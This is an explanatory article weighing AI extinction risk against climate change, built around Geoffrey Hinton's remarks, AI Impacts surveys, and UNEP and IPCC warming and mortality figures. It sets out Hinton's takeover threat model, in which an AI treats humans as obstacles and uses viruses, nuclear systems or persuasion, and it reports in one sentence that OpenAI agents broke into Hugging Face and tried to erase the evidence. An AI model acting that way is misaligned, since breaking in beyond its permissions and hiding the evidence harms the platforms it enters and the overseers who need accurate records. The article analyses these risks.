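# AI extinction risk and climate change as priorities: how experts compare them

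## What did Geoffrey Hinton claim about AI and climate change?

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI might prove more urgent than climate change, a comparison many people have repeated. Governments, charities and researchers compare the two problems because they have to decide how much effort each deserves. AI extinction risk is the probability that AI, by some stated date, kills all humans or leaves too few alive for the species to recover. Climate change is the heating of the planet, mostly from burning coal, oil and gas. Nobody has observed either one ending a civilisation, but climate science draws on decades of measurements, while the case about AI rests mostly on arguments and experts' guesses.

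Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, made his name with neural networks, the basis of today's AI. These are programs built from many simple connected units that learn by changing the strength of the connections. He recalls in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most computer scientists once thought the approach was nonsense. He worked for Google from 2013 to 2023, shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel) with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. That record explains why newspapers call him the "godfather of AI" and why people listened to him, but his work in machine learning gives him no special authority on climate change.

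### The Reuters interview

Hinton had just resigned from Google, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. Coulter (2023) reported the interview for Reuters on 5 May, and Inquirer Technology's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’* (2023) has the full text. Hinton made three points about climate in seven short sentences.

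Hinton said he thought the risk from AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He called climate change "a huge risk too" and said he wouldn't like to devalue it or tell anyone to stop worrying about it. He said that with climate change "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do."

Some of the coverage confused a more urgent threat with a bigger one. A more urgent threat needs attention sooner, but it isn't necessarily more likely or more damaging. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reported the same remarks for Fortune three days later and wrote that even the threat of climate change "doesn't compare to A.I." Hinton had not said that. Daniel does quote the line about climate change being a huge risk, so a careful reader could have noticed the error.

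That spring thousands of people, including Bengio and Elon Musk, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Hinton shared their worry but told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" and that he wanted a lot of resources put into working out what to do. According to Daniel, he had also told CNN that if the United States stopped, China wouldn't. On the day of the Reuters interview he wrote on Twitter that development should continue, with "comparable resources" going into safety, meaning comparable to what goes into building the technology. He wasn't asking anyone to take money out of climate policy.

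### Probability, severity, urgency and tractability

Hinton's remark is easy to misread because "priority" combines several questions: how likely a harm is by a given date (probability), how bad it would be (severity), how soon people must start acting for the action to work (urgency), and how much of the problem extra effort would solve (tractability). A harm can easily rank high on one of these and low on another. The Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, which is about as probable and as severe as a harm gets, but it isn't urgent. A pan of burning oil in a kitchen is urgent, since there is perhaps a minute to act, even though it is trivial for the planet.

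Hinton compared AI with climate change in terms of urgency. He also addressed severity, telling Reuters that AI is an "existential risk", a term that covers extinction and usually also permanent disempowerment, a lasting and severe loss of human control over the future. But he gave no probability for either danger and didn't say which would do more harm, so someone could agree with everything he said in the interview and still think climate change is the more likely catastrophe. He didn't use any of the formal methods for combining all four quantities into a priority.

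Hinton's contrast between the remedies is about tractability, and it's less obvious which problem that makes the higher priority. If nobody knows what to do about AI, a year of work on it may achieve nothing, while a year spent replacing coal plants would cut emissions by a fairly predictable amount. That gives climate campaigners a good argument. But the lack of a remedy could also make AI more urgent, because finding one takes time. If the research needs ten years and the dangerous systems are ten years away, the research has to start today.

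Hinton clearly thinks the work needs to start early. At a news conference in October 2024, according to the University of Toronto, he said that nobody currently knows how to avoid the catastrophic scenarios, and "That's why we urgently need more research." This argument works only if the dangerous systems are close. In 2023 he told Reuters that they were "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", but he gave no dates.

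### How software could kill everyone

In Stockholm in December 2024, Hinton distinguished between harm from people misusing AI and harm from AI systems taking over (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*).

Most of the misuse on his list would come nowhere near causing extinction: lost jobs, faked videos at election time, more convincing phishing emails. Biology is the exception, because he expects AI to make it relatively easy to design something like the Covid virus, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos." He thinks companies make this worse by publishing a model's weights, the connection strengths it has learned, because anyone can then retrain the model for their own purposes. But Covid killed well under one per cent of humanity, so extinction through misuse would require something far worse than his example.

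The argument about loss of control goes in steps:

- Companies build systems more intelligent than people. Hinton says leading researchers disagree about when this will happen and hardly at all about whether. In University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024) he explains what changed his own mind: digital systems share what they have learned with one another so much better than people do that they are probably "just a better form of intelligence than us".
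- Nobody fully knows how such a system will behave. Engineers write the procedure by which a network learns, and the network then extracts its structure from data. No programmer wrote the result.
- The system pursues goals, and people get in the way. Hinton made this point to Channel 4 News in 2026, in an interview that 24 часа's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* summarises: an AI that saw humans as an obstacle could easily get rid of them.
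- It finds the means. He suggested new viruses, or access to the systems that control nuclear weapons. In 2023, as Daniel reports, he had pointed to persuasion as well: machines that can't pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers."
- People fail to stop it. Hinton knows of only one good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he notes that evolution put a lot of work into that.

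None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. A very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily have a goal that people obstruct, and the example of the baby is weak evidence about machines either way. Hinton doesn't claim otherwise. In the Stockholm interview, he said that people who say it will all be fine are crazy, and that people who say AI will inevitably take over are "crazy too". He therefore argues for basic research on how to control AI while there is time.

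### The one-sentence statement, and two numbers

Later in May 2023, Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks" like nuclear war and pandemics. The statement is quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

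The Statement on AI Risk doesn't mention climate change, but little can be inferred from the omission. It lists pandemics and nuclear war only as examples and gives no reason for choosing them. It also places AI "alongside" other risks, not above them. The hundreds of researchers who signed it agreed that extinction from AI is among the world's large problems, but signing didn't commit them to Hinton's comparison with climate change.

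Hinton has since put different numbers on the danger. Common Dreams, in an article ahead of a congressional briefing in September 2026, reports that he estimates a 10–20% chance that AI could cause human extinction within three decades. The sentence is a paraphrase and doesn't date the estimate. If Anyone Builds It quotes him as saying in 2024 that the risk of "the existential threat" is "more than 50 percent".

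Part of the gap may come from the question. Extinction within thirty years is a narrower event than an existential threat with no deadline, which could include humans surviving under machines they no longer control. It's also possible that he says different things on different occasions, as most people would if asked for the probability of something without precedent. Either way, nobody should quote the 10–20% as though it were a measurement. (He isn't alone in giving a figure that high: in a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, 48% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome.)

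*If Anyone Builds It* objects that such probability estimates don't show whether people think the disaster can be prevented, which matters for setting priorities. Two people may give the same high number, one because she thinks the world can't prevent the disaster and the other because he thinks it can but won't.

### From "utterly unrealistic" to "we need to slow down"

In December 2024 Hinton guessed that AI smarter than people had a 50% chance of arriving in four to 19 years. By then he wanted governments to force large companies to spend more on safety research, but he still talked mainly about research. In October 2025 he went further and signed a petition for a ban on the "reckless development of superintelligence", The National (2025) reported.

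On 16 September 2026, Hinton took his warning to Congress. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) announced a private, bipartisan one-hour briefing with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which takes the quote from NBC News. "We need to slow down," he said. He said that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years and that AI has begun designing better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

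Hinton's one-year figure is a claim about urgency. It sets a deadline for starting and does not forecast deaths in 2027. The Korean broadcaster SBS went considerably further than his answer in its headline, *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which says control will probably be lost within a year if nobody builds safeguards.

According to SBS, nearly all the members who came were Democrats. The one Republican, Senator John Kennedy, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior independent species would have to be taken seriously, and that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. His first remark is an argument that a severe enough harm deserves attention even if its probability is small, and it isn't about the one-year deadline.

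Hinton's view of the remedy has changed since 2023. Signing a petition against reckless development doesn't strictly contradict calling a six-month pause unrealistic, since a person can want something he doesn't expect to get. His statements about China are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he gave Chinese competition as a reason an American halt wouldn't work. By 2026, according to 24 часа, he rejected the argument that development must continue so that China doesn't overtake the West.

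In an interview the Guardian published on 3 November 2026, Hinton said he didn't consider himself a catastrophist about AI, though he also said humanity might have been better off never developing it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. He expects an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027 and thinks an accident on that scale might make governments pay attention. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* gives his examples, a cyberattack on power infrastructure or an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. Either would be serious but far short of extinction.

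### Has he repeated the comparison with climate change?

Hinton repeated half of this claim in October 2024, when he brought up climate change unprompted in a telephone interview with the Nobel committee's website. He said in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* that everybody knows what to do about climate change, but that the political will is missing, as is the willingness of large companies that make big profits. With AI, he said, people have "much less idea of what's going to happen" and are just as unsure how to respond.

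Two months later, after his Nobel lecture, Hinton compared AI to "the early days of climate change". He said scientists first have to find the cause and agree on a fix, and then somebody has to get politicians to act. With AI, he said, "we haven't finished the first thing yet."

On both occasions, he neither repeated nor retracted the claim that AI was the more urgent problem. He presumably still believes it, since he gives Congress about a year to act, but that is an inference from his later warnings, and in accounts of those warnings he draws his comparison with nuclear accidents, not climate change. He has clearly stood by only his claim about remedies.

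### Present harms, understanding and political will

One objection is that AI already harms identifiable people, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. Hinton accepts much of this. In the Stockholm interview he called the short-term risks "very important and very urgent". But if job losses and cyberattacks are also very urgent, urgency alone can't justify putting extinction first, and the case for doing so has to rest on its severity.

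Hinton is less worried than others about discrimination by AI. He says a model trained on parole records that favoured white prisoners will favour them too, but researchers can freeze the model and measure its bias, whereas people behave differently when they know they are being measured. That's a fair point, but someone still has to measure the bias and correct it.

Other critics doubt that these systems are intelligent at all. Hinton mentions linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, who deny that language models understand anything, and scientists who call the models a statistical trick. He replies that neural networks handle language much better than anything the Chomsky school has produced. That leaves open whether they understand language, but they may be dangerous whether or not they understand anything. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face,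 a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to erase the evidence.

Hinton's remedy for climate change, "you just stop burning carbon", is simple to state, but by his own account in 2024 governments and profitable companies won't apply it. That makes climate change less tractable than he made it sound to Reuters. In the Guardian interview, he accused the heads of leading AI companies of understanding the risks but preferring to make money. If he's right, AI has the same political problem as climate change, plus a scientific problem that is largely solved for climate change.

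A climate campaigner could reasonably conclude that any additional money should go to climate change, because its remedy is known. Hinton's proposals partly avoid this competition for money, since he wants AI companies to fund the safety research, and they were not going to spend that money on climate measures. It is harder to keep the two causes from competing for political attention, because a legislature that spends a week on AI has one week less for everything else.

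## Could climate change cause human extinction?

Climate change probably won't cause human extinction, though researchers have studied the worst cases far less than the likely ones. For climate change to kill everyone, the planet would have to get much hotter, and the heat would have to lead to deaths everywhere, in rich and cold countries as well as poor and hot ones. Climate scientists have estimated how much the planet could warm, but hardly anyone has estimated how many people would die as a result. The number of deaths would depend on farms, borders and governments as much as on temperature.

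### How hot could it get by 2100?

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) tracks their progress in its annual Emissions Gap Report. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*, which covered the newest edition on 21 October 2026. In the executive summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints, UNEP concludes that warming will inevitably exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. On the best path still open, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and comes back down by 2100. That path requires countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their pledges, if fully met, would cut emissions by 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

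Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for 2100. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' climate policies, published projections close to UNEP's in November, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| If governments… | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker (range) |
|---|---|---|
| continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4) |
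| meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C (2.1–3.2) |
| also meet binding long-term targets | – | 2.1°C (1.7–2.6) |
| do everything they have announced, including net zero | 2.1°C | 1.9°C (1.5–2.4) |

Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, explains that the world has a 66% chance of staying below UNEP's figure of 2.8°C. That leaves about a one in three chance of exceeding it, and UNEP puts the chance of exceeding 3.4°C at one in ten. On current policies, the temperature also keeps rising after 2100.

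UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its projection of warming under current policies to 2.8°C, from 3.1°C the year before, and its projection under countries' pledges to 2.3–2.5°C. The projection for pledges has since risen to 2.6°C because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* overstates how much the outlook has improved. It says most estimates of worst-case warming by 2100 are now 3°C or less, but UNEP's figures give a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.4°C, which is not an especially remote case. Skeptical Science's *Getting climate risk wrong* is more accurate in saying that nobody can yet rule out more than 4°C, even on the emissions path the world now seems to be following.

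### The IPCC's position

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research, completed its Sixth Assessment Report in 2023. The report gives no probability of human extinction, and none of its scenarios ends with humans extinct. It discusses extinction only for other species. For people, it describes deaths from heat, hunger and disease, and places becoming harder to live in, with more damage as the temperature rises.

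This isn't a finding that extinction can't happen, because the IPCC assesses existing research and there is little to assess. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that, by the IPCC's own account, there are few quantitative estimates of the total damage from warming of 3°C or more. It also cites a text search of IPCC reports which found that they cover such temperatures less than their probability warrants.

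Luke Kemp, the lead author, studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge. He and his co-authors call warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme climate change". They define global catastrophic risk as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. They call the loss of a tenth "decimation", and admit that both thresholds are partly arbitrary. UNEP's figures put the chance of extreme climate change under current policies at between one in ten and one in three. UNEP has no comparable figure for a catastrophe on Kemp's definition, which would kill about two billion people.

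### A more sensitive climate

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount, so the eventual warming is about

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where S is the sensitivity, C is the new concentration and C₀ is the old one. Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million. At 560 parts per million, a sensitivity of 3°C means 3°C of warming, and a sensitivity of 5°C means 5°C from exactly the same amount of carbon dioxide.

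The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO2, is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C. Very high values are more probable than very low ones, so a surprise is more likely to be a bad one. Kemp and colleagues give an 18% probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with the likely range they also quote. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves at most 34% outside the range. If that is split evenly between the two ends, at most 17% lies above 4°C, and less than that above 4.5°C.

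The upper bound depends on the assumptions. In BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*, a co-author of the book *Climate Shock* describes an assessment that lowered it from 4.5°C to 3.9°C, but returned it to 4.5°C under other assumptions. UNEP's one-in-ten chance of 3.4°C already allows for uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds, so adding a sensitive climate as a separate danger would count the same risk twice.

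The effects of very high warming on people are much less clear. Kemp and colleagues cite academic studies that call warming above 5°C "beyond catastrophic" and above 6°C an indisputable global catastrophe. But the closest attempts they found to work out how warming might lead to extinction are popular science books. One of them, *Our Final Warning*, concludes that 6°C would imperil the survival of the species. It gives no probability for this, and 6°C is far above any warming UNEP expects this century.

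### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Arctic permafrost, for example, releases methane and carbon dioxide as it thaws, and the Amazon loses carbon through drought and fire. Land and oceans may also absorb a smaller share of what people emit. Kemp and colleagues say that models often leave out such feedbacks. They worry most about a cascade, in which crossing one threshold makes crossing the next more likely. Warming could then continue even as emissions fell.

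Kemp and colleagues' most extreme example involves stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud that shade large parts of the subtropical oceans. In simulations, these clouds suddenly break up when carbon dioxide reaches around 1,200 parts per million, almost three times today's level, adding about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues say the world could approach that concentration by 2100, but only the highest emissions paths get near it this century. They call such effects "largely speculative" and acknowledge that other feedbacks may dampen the warming.

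They also point out that climate change played a part in each of the five great mass extinctions, and that people are now adding carbon to the air faster than at any known time in the geological record. In the IPCC's worst scenarios, temperatures by the 22nd century would match those of the Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago. This is good reason to fear for ecosystems, but weaker evidence that humans would die out, because mammals, including early primates, did well in the Eocene, and no earlier species could store grain or move its farms. However, large farming societies arose only after the climate stabilized about 12,000 years ago, and people have never had to feed billions in a climate like the Eocene's.

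Many of the changes would also be slow. An ice sheet takes centuries or longer to melt. Losing the world's coastal cities over that time would be a disaster, but most of their residents could move.

### Heat beyond human tolerance

People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is hot and humid enough. Physiologists measure this combination of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade will eventually overheat and die. Laboratory experiments suggest the limit is several degrees lower for many people.

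Kemp and colleagues use a simpler measure, an average annual temperature above 29°C. Only 0.8% of the Earth's land is that hot today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and about 30 million people live there. They expect around two billion people to live in such heat by about 2070 if emissions are medium-high and the population grows fast.

That number measures exposure to heat and is a poor guide to deaths, since thirty million people already live at these temperatures. The projection also assumes that people will live where population forecasts place them, with nobody moving to escape the heat. It assumes about 2.8°C of warming by 2070, a level UNEP projects for 2100 under current policies.

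Extinction would require deadly heat nearly everywhere. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that warming of 11–12°C would spread unsurvivable heat to the regions where most people now live. Even then, people could live in some cold and high places, though they might not be able to grow enough food there.

### Crop failure in several regions at once

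Countries normally make up for a bad harvest by importing food, but this stops working if harvests fail in the main exporting countries in the same year. Kemp and colleagues report that, for the four biggest maize-producing regions, the chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7% a year at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They say these regions account for 87% of the world's maize production, but the study behind the figure counted 87% of exports, a much smaller quantity. Exports are still what matter to a country that can't feed itself.

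A simultaneous loss on that scale would push up prices and could starve people who already spend most of their income on food. It wouldn't starve everyone, because much of the world's maize feeds animals, farmers would switch crops or plant elsewhere, and rich countries would outbid poor ones for whatever was left. Their buying power would help the species survive without helping the poor. For humanity to die out this way, harvests of nearly all crops would have to fail on every continent for longer than food stores last. Kemp and colleagues don't offer a study of that case.

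### War and weakened societies

Climate change might also kill people by causing political instability. Drought, lost income and migration put pressure on governments, some governments fall, and neighbouring countries become involved. Kemp and colleagues compare this to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when failures in one part of the system caused failures in others.

"Climate Endgame" overlays a map of extreme heat in about 2070 on an index of state fragility, and marks the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The overlap between extreme heat and fragile states is striking, but the index dates from 2021, so the map doesn't account for how states may change by 2070. The paper describes the map as a rough proxy. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment found that extreme weather has had only a small effect on civil wars so far, and that other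 factors mattered much more.

Climate change has also contributed to the fall or transformation of earlier societies, but humanity survived. For modern climate change to lead to extinction, there would probably have to be another catastrophe as well, such as a nuclear war from which a hotter world couldn't recover. Climate change would then be an indirect cause of extinction. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it adds to the risk of such a war.

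Governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, but if war or societal collapse interrupted the spraying, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. Kemp and colleagues think this technique could improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse.

### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

Kemp and colleagues say that few people have studied these dangers because the Paris targets drew research towards 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and because scientific culture encourages researchers to understate risks rather than seem alarmist. They also acknowledge that the work is difficult because the dangers interact. They want researchers to ask how climate change could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill very large numbers of people, where societies are fragile, and how these dangers combine with others.

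They argue for doing so mostly because a government that wants to limit the worst outcome has to know what that outcome is. They also think fear can be useful, and cite 1980s research on nuclear winter, which strengthened the disarmament movement. In the press release for the paper, *Climate change* (2022), Kemp calls ignoring the worst cases "naive risk-management at best and fatally foolish at worst."

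In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, a reply in the same journal, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that such scenarios deserved study but denied that anyone was neglecting them. They argued that recent science and public debate already prioritize catastrophe, and that exaggerating the likelihood of calamity is also dangerous. Part of the argument concerned how often a volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment uses the two highest emissions scenarios. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke adds that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, regularly uses apocalyptic language in his speeches.

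Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied that counting uses of those scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. Their argument is stronger on this point, because running an emissions scenario through a climate model produces a temperature, not an estimate of which governments would fall or how many people would starve. Even a large number of papers on crop yields at 4°C could leave those questions unanswered.

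But Burgess and colleagues have a valid complaint about how researchers choose their scenarios. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues defended the highest emissions path as the closest match to cumulative emissions so far, but acknowledged that cheap renewable energy might change this. UNEP's current figures are well below that path. Climate researchers seem to have used too many improbable emissions scenarios and also written very little about what an improbable outcome would do to people.

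### Has anyone put a number on extinction?

In October 2023, the MIT Climate Portal, a public information site run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed whether climate change will drive humans extinct. Adam Schlosser, deputy director of MIT's Joint Program on the Science and Policy of Global Change, rated the odds as very low, if not zero, but said there are grave dangers short of extinction. Schlosser works on climate models, but his answer is his own judgement rather than a model result.

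The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about one in 1,000 that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, but that category includes outcomes that people survive.

Some economists think the exact probability matters less than how it compares with the damage. Gernot Wagner, who wrote *Climate Shock* with Martin Weitzman, draws on Weitzman's "dismal theorem". The expected loss from warming is the damage at each temperature multiplied by the probability of that temperature, added up over all temperatures. If damage grows fast enough as the probability shrinks, the total is infinite and the rarest outcomes dominate it. The theorem is a good reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but it can't show that they include extinction, because Weitzman has to assume how bad the damage gets at temperatures no society has experienced.

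### How many people could die?

Estimates of deaths short of extinction are much easier to find. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress.

R. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) adds an estimate of how death rates change with temperature, based on earlier health studies, to a standard economic model of climate change. It projects about 83 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C by 2100, and about 9 million if it reaches 2.4°C. It also estimates that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one death by the end of the century.

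Today's projections are much nearer his lower path than his higher one, so anyone who quotes the 83 million figure should also quote the 4.1°C of warming it assumes. The uncertainty is also very wide. At the low end of his range, extra carbon dioxide saves lives because warmer winters kill fewer people. His central estimate leaves out deaths from floods, storms, crop failure and war, so it may be too low. *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton et al., 2022) shows that the effects depend greatly on where people live and what they can afford, with cold places benefiting and poor, hot ones losing heavily.

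A total of 83 million deaths over eighty years would average about a million a year and equal roughly 1% of today's population. That would be a terrible toll, but far below the 10% that Kemp and colleagues call decimation.

In *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* (2023), Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt estimate roughly a billion deaths if warming reaches 2°C. They use a rule of thumb that burning 1,000 tonnes of fossil carbon causes one future death. They offer the rule as an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the true figure could be several times smaller or larger, which limits its use in a comparison with AI.

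The historical record gives some grounds for optimism. According to the Breakthrough Institute's essay, deaths per head from extreme weather have fallen by a factor of 25 or more over the past century, while the planet warmed. Forecasts, sturdier buildings and higher incomes explain much of that decline and should keep helping. But these protections have limits even in rich countries. Climate Action Tracker puts Europe's death toll in the summer of 2026 at more than 50,000.

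### What climate scientists expect

Several surveys have asked climate scientists how much warming they expect, rather than how much models project under fixed policies. In 2021 the journal *Nature* contacted the 233 scientists who wrote an IPCC report on the physical science. Of the 92 who answered, six in ten expected at least 3°C by 2100. In 2024 the Guardian heard from 380 senior IPCC authors and editors, of whom nearly 80% expected at least 2.5°C and only 6% thought the world would limit warming to 1.5°C. Seth Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 IPCC authors for a study also published in 2024, and the median answer was 2.7°C.

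Most of the scientists who received the *Nature* and Guardian questionnaires didn't reply, and the more worried ones may have been more likely to. Their forecasts also depend partly on politics, in which a glaciologist, for example, has no special expertise. Even so, the answers are close to UNEP's and Climate Action Tracker's projections.

None of the three surveys reported a probability of human extinction, so there is no climate equivalent of the 2022 survey of AI researchers. Schlosser's answer suggests that climate scientists would give much lower probabilities than the AI researchers did, but he is only one scientist.

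## How likely do AI researchers think extinction from AI is?

The typical AI researcher puts a 5–10% chance on AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. That range comes from surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Respondents could count outcomes that humans would survive, and their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The most recent answers are from December 2024. Other surveys, which asked different people or asked in a different way, have found both much more and much less concern.

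### Who takes the AI Impacts survey?

AI Impacts selects researchers by where they have published, regardless of their views on AI risk. In 2016 and 2022 it contacted authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 352 and 738 responses. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%.

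The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts pays respondents, typically $50, and sends many reminders. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace says she tested the questions on people who said aloud what they thought each one meant.

This is a good way to learn what people who build AI think. But a researcher who publishes on image recognition may know nothing about engineered viruses or the control of nuclear weapons, and Hinton's account of how AI could kill everyone includes both.

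In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 95% of respondents answered one of three versions of the extinction question. Only about a quarter answered the version about extinction within 100 years, because AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of questions so that it can ask more questions overall. Some critics mistakenly concluded that the rest had skipped that question.

### What counts as "extremely bad"?

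AI Impacts asks about extinction in two ways. One question tells respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist some day. Respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best is "extremely good", such as a future in which people flourish as never before, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since extinction is only an example, a respondent might equally be thinking of a permanent global dictatorship.

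The second question, which AI Impacts added in 2022, does not include this assumption. Respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes outcomes in which humans survive. The general version has no time limit. One variant is limited to outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and another, added in 2023, covers only the next 100 years.

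Grace says she chose the broad wording to include anything that would effectively end humanity. She accepts that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and she thinks the share may be low because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. A person who answers 10% might mean 9% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction. Every figure from AI Impacts is therefore an upper limit on the probability the respondent gives to extinction alone.

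The table shows the median answers, with means in brackets for 2023 and 2024. The 2016 figure is from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 figures are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For 2024, the Hungarian business site Portfolio gives separate results only for the general wording.

| Round | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Extinction or disempowerment, general | …from inability to control AI | …within 100 years |
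|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 5% | 5% | 10% | not asked |
| 2023 | 5% (9%) | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (19.4%) | 5% (14.4%) |
| 2024 | – | 10% (18.3%) | – | – |

The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows that the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10% over the same years, while "on balance bad" rose from 10% to 15%. Some of that change may come from the 2023 survey drawing researchers from more conferences.

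### Why is the mean so much higher than the median?

Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, 16%. If the most worried researcher lowers her answer from 64% to 14%, the mean drops to 6% and the median stays at 5%.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered the general question in 2023 and that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. So at least one researcher in twenty said 0%, and at least one in twenty said 70% or more.

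The median describes someone in the middle of the field, while the mean is also pulled up by the highest estimates. The mean here is about three times the median, so a newspaper can make the same survey sound much more frightening by quoting it. Grace concludes that when experts disagree this much, most of them must be fairly inaccurate, although the group as a whole might still be about right.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

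### The December 2024 answers

AI Impacts published its newest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The page wrongly calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, since AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied (about 10%). After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the general question about the chance of extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 1,489 people answered, and their mean answer was 18.2%. Of these, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

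The median on the general question had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but opinion may have changed only slightly. Most people answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can double the median. If 49 researchers in 100 say 10% or more and the other 51 say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 then switch from 5% to 10%, it becomes 10%. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. The mean on the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

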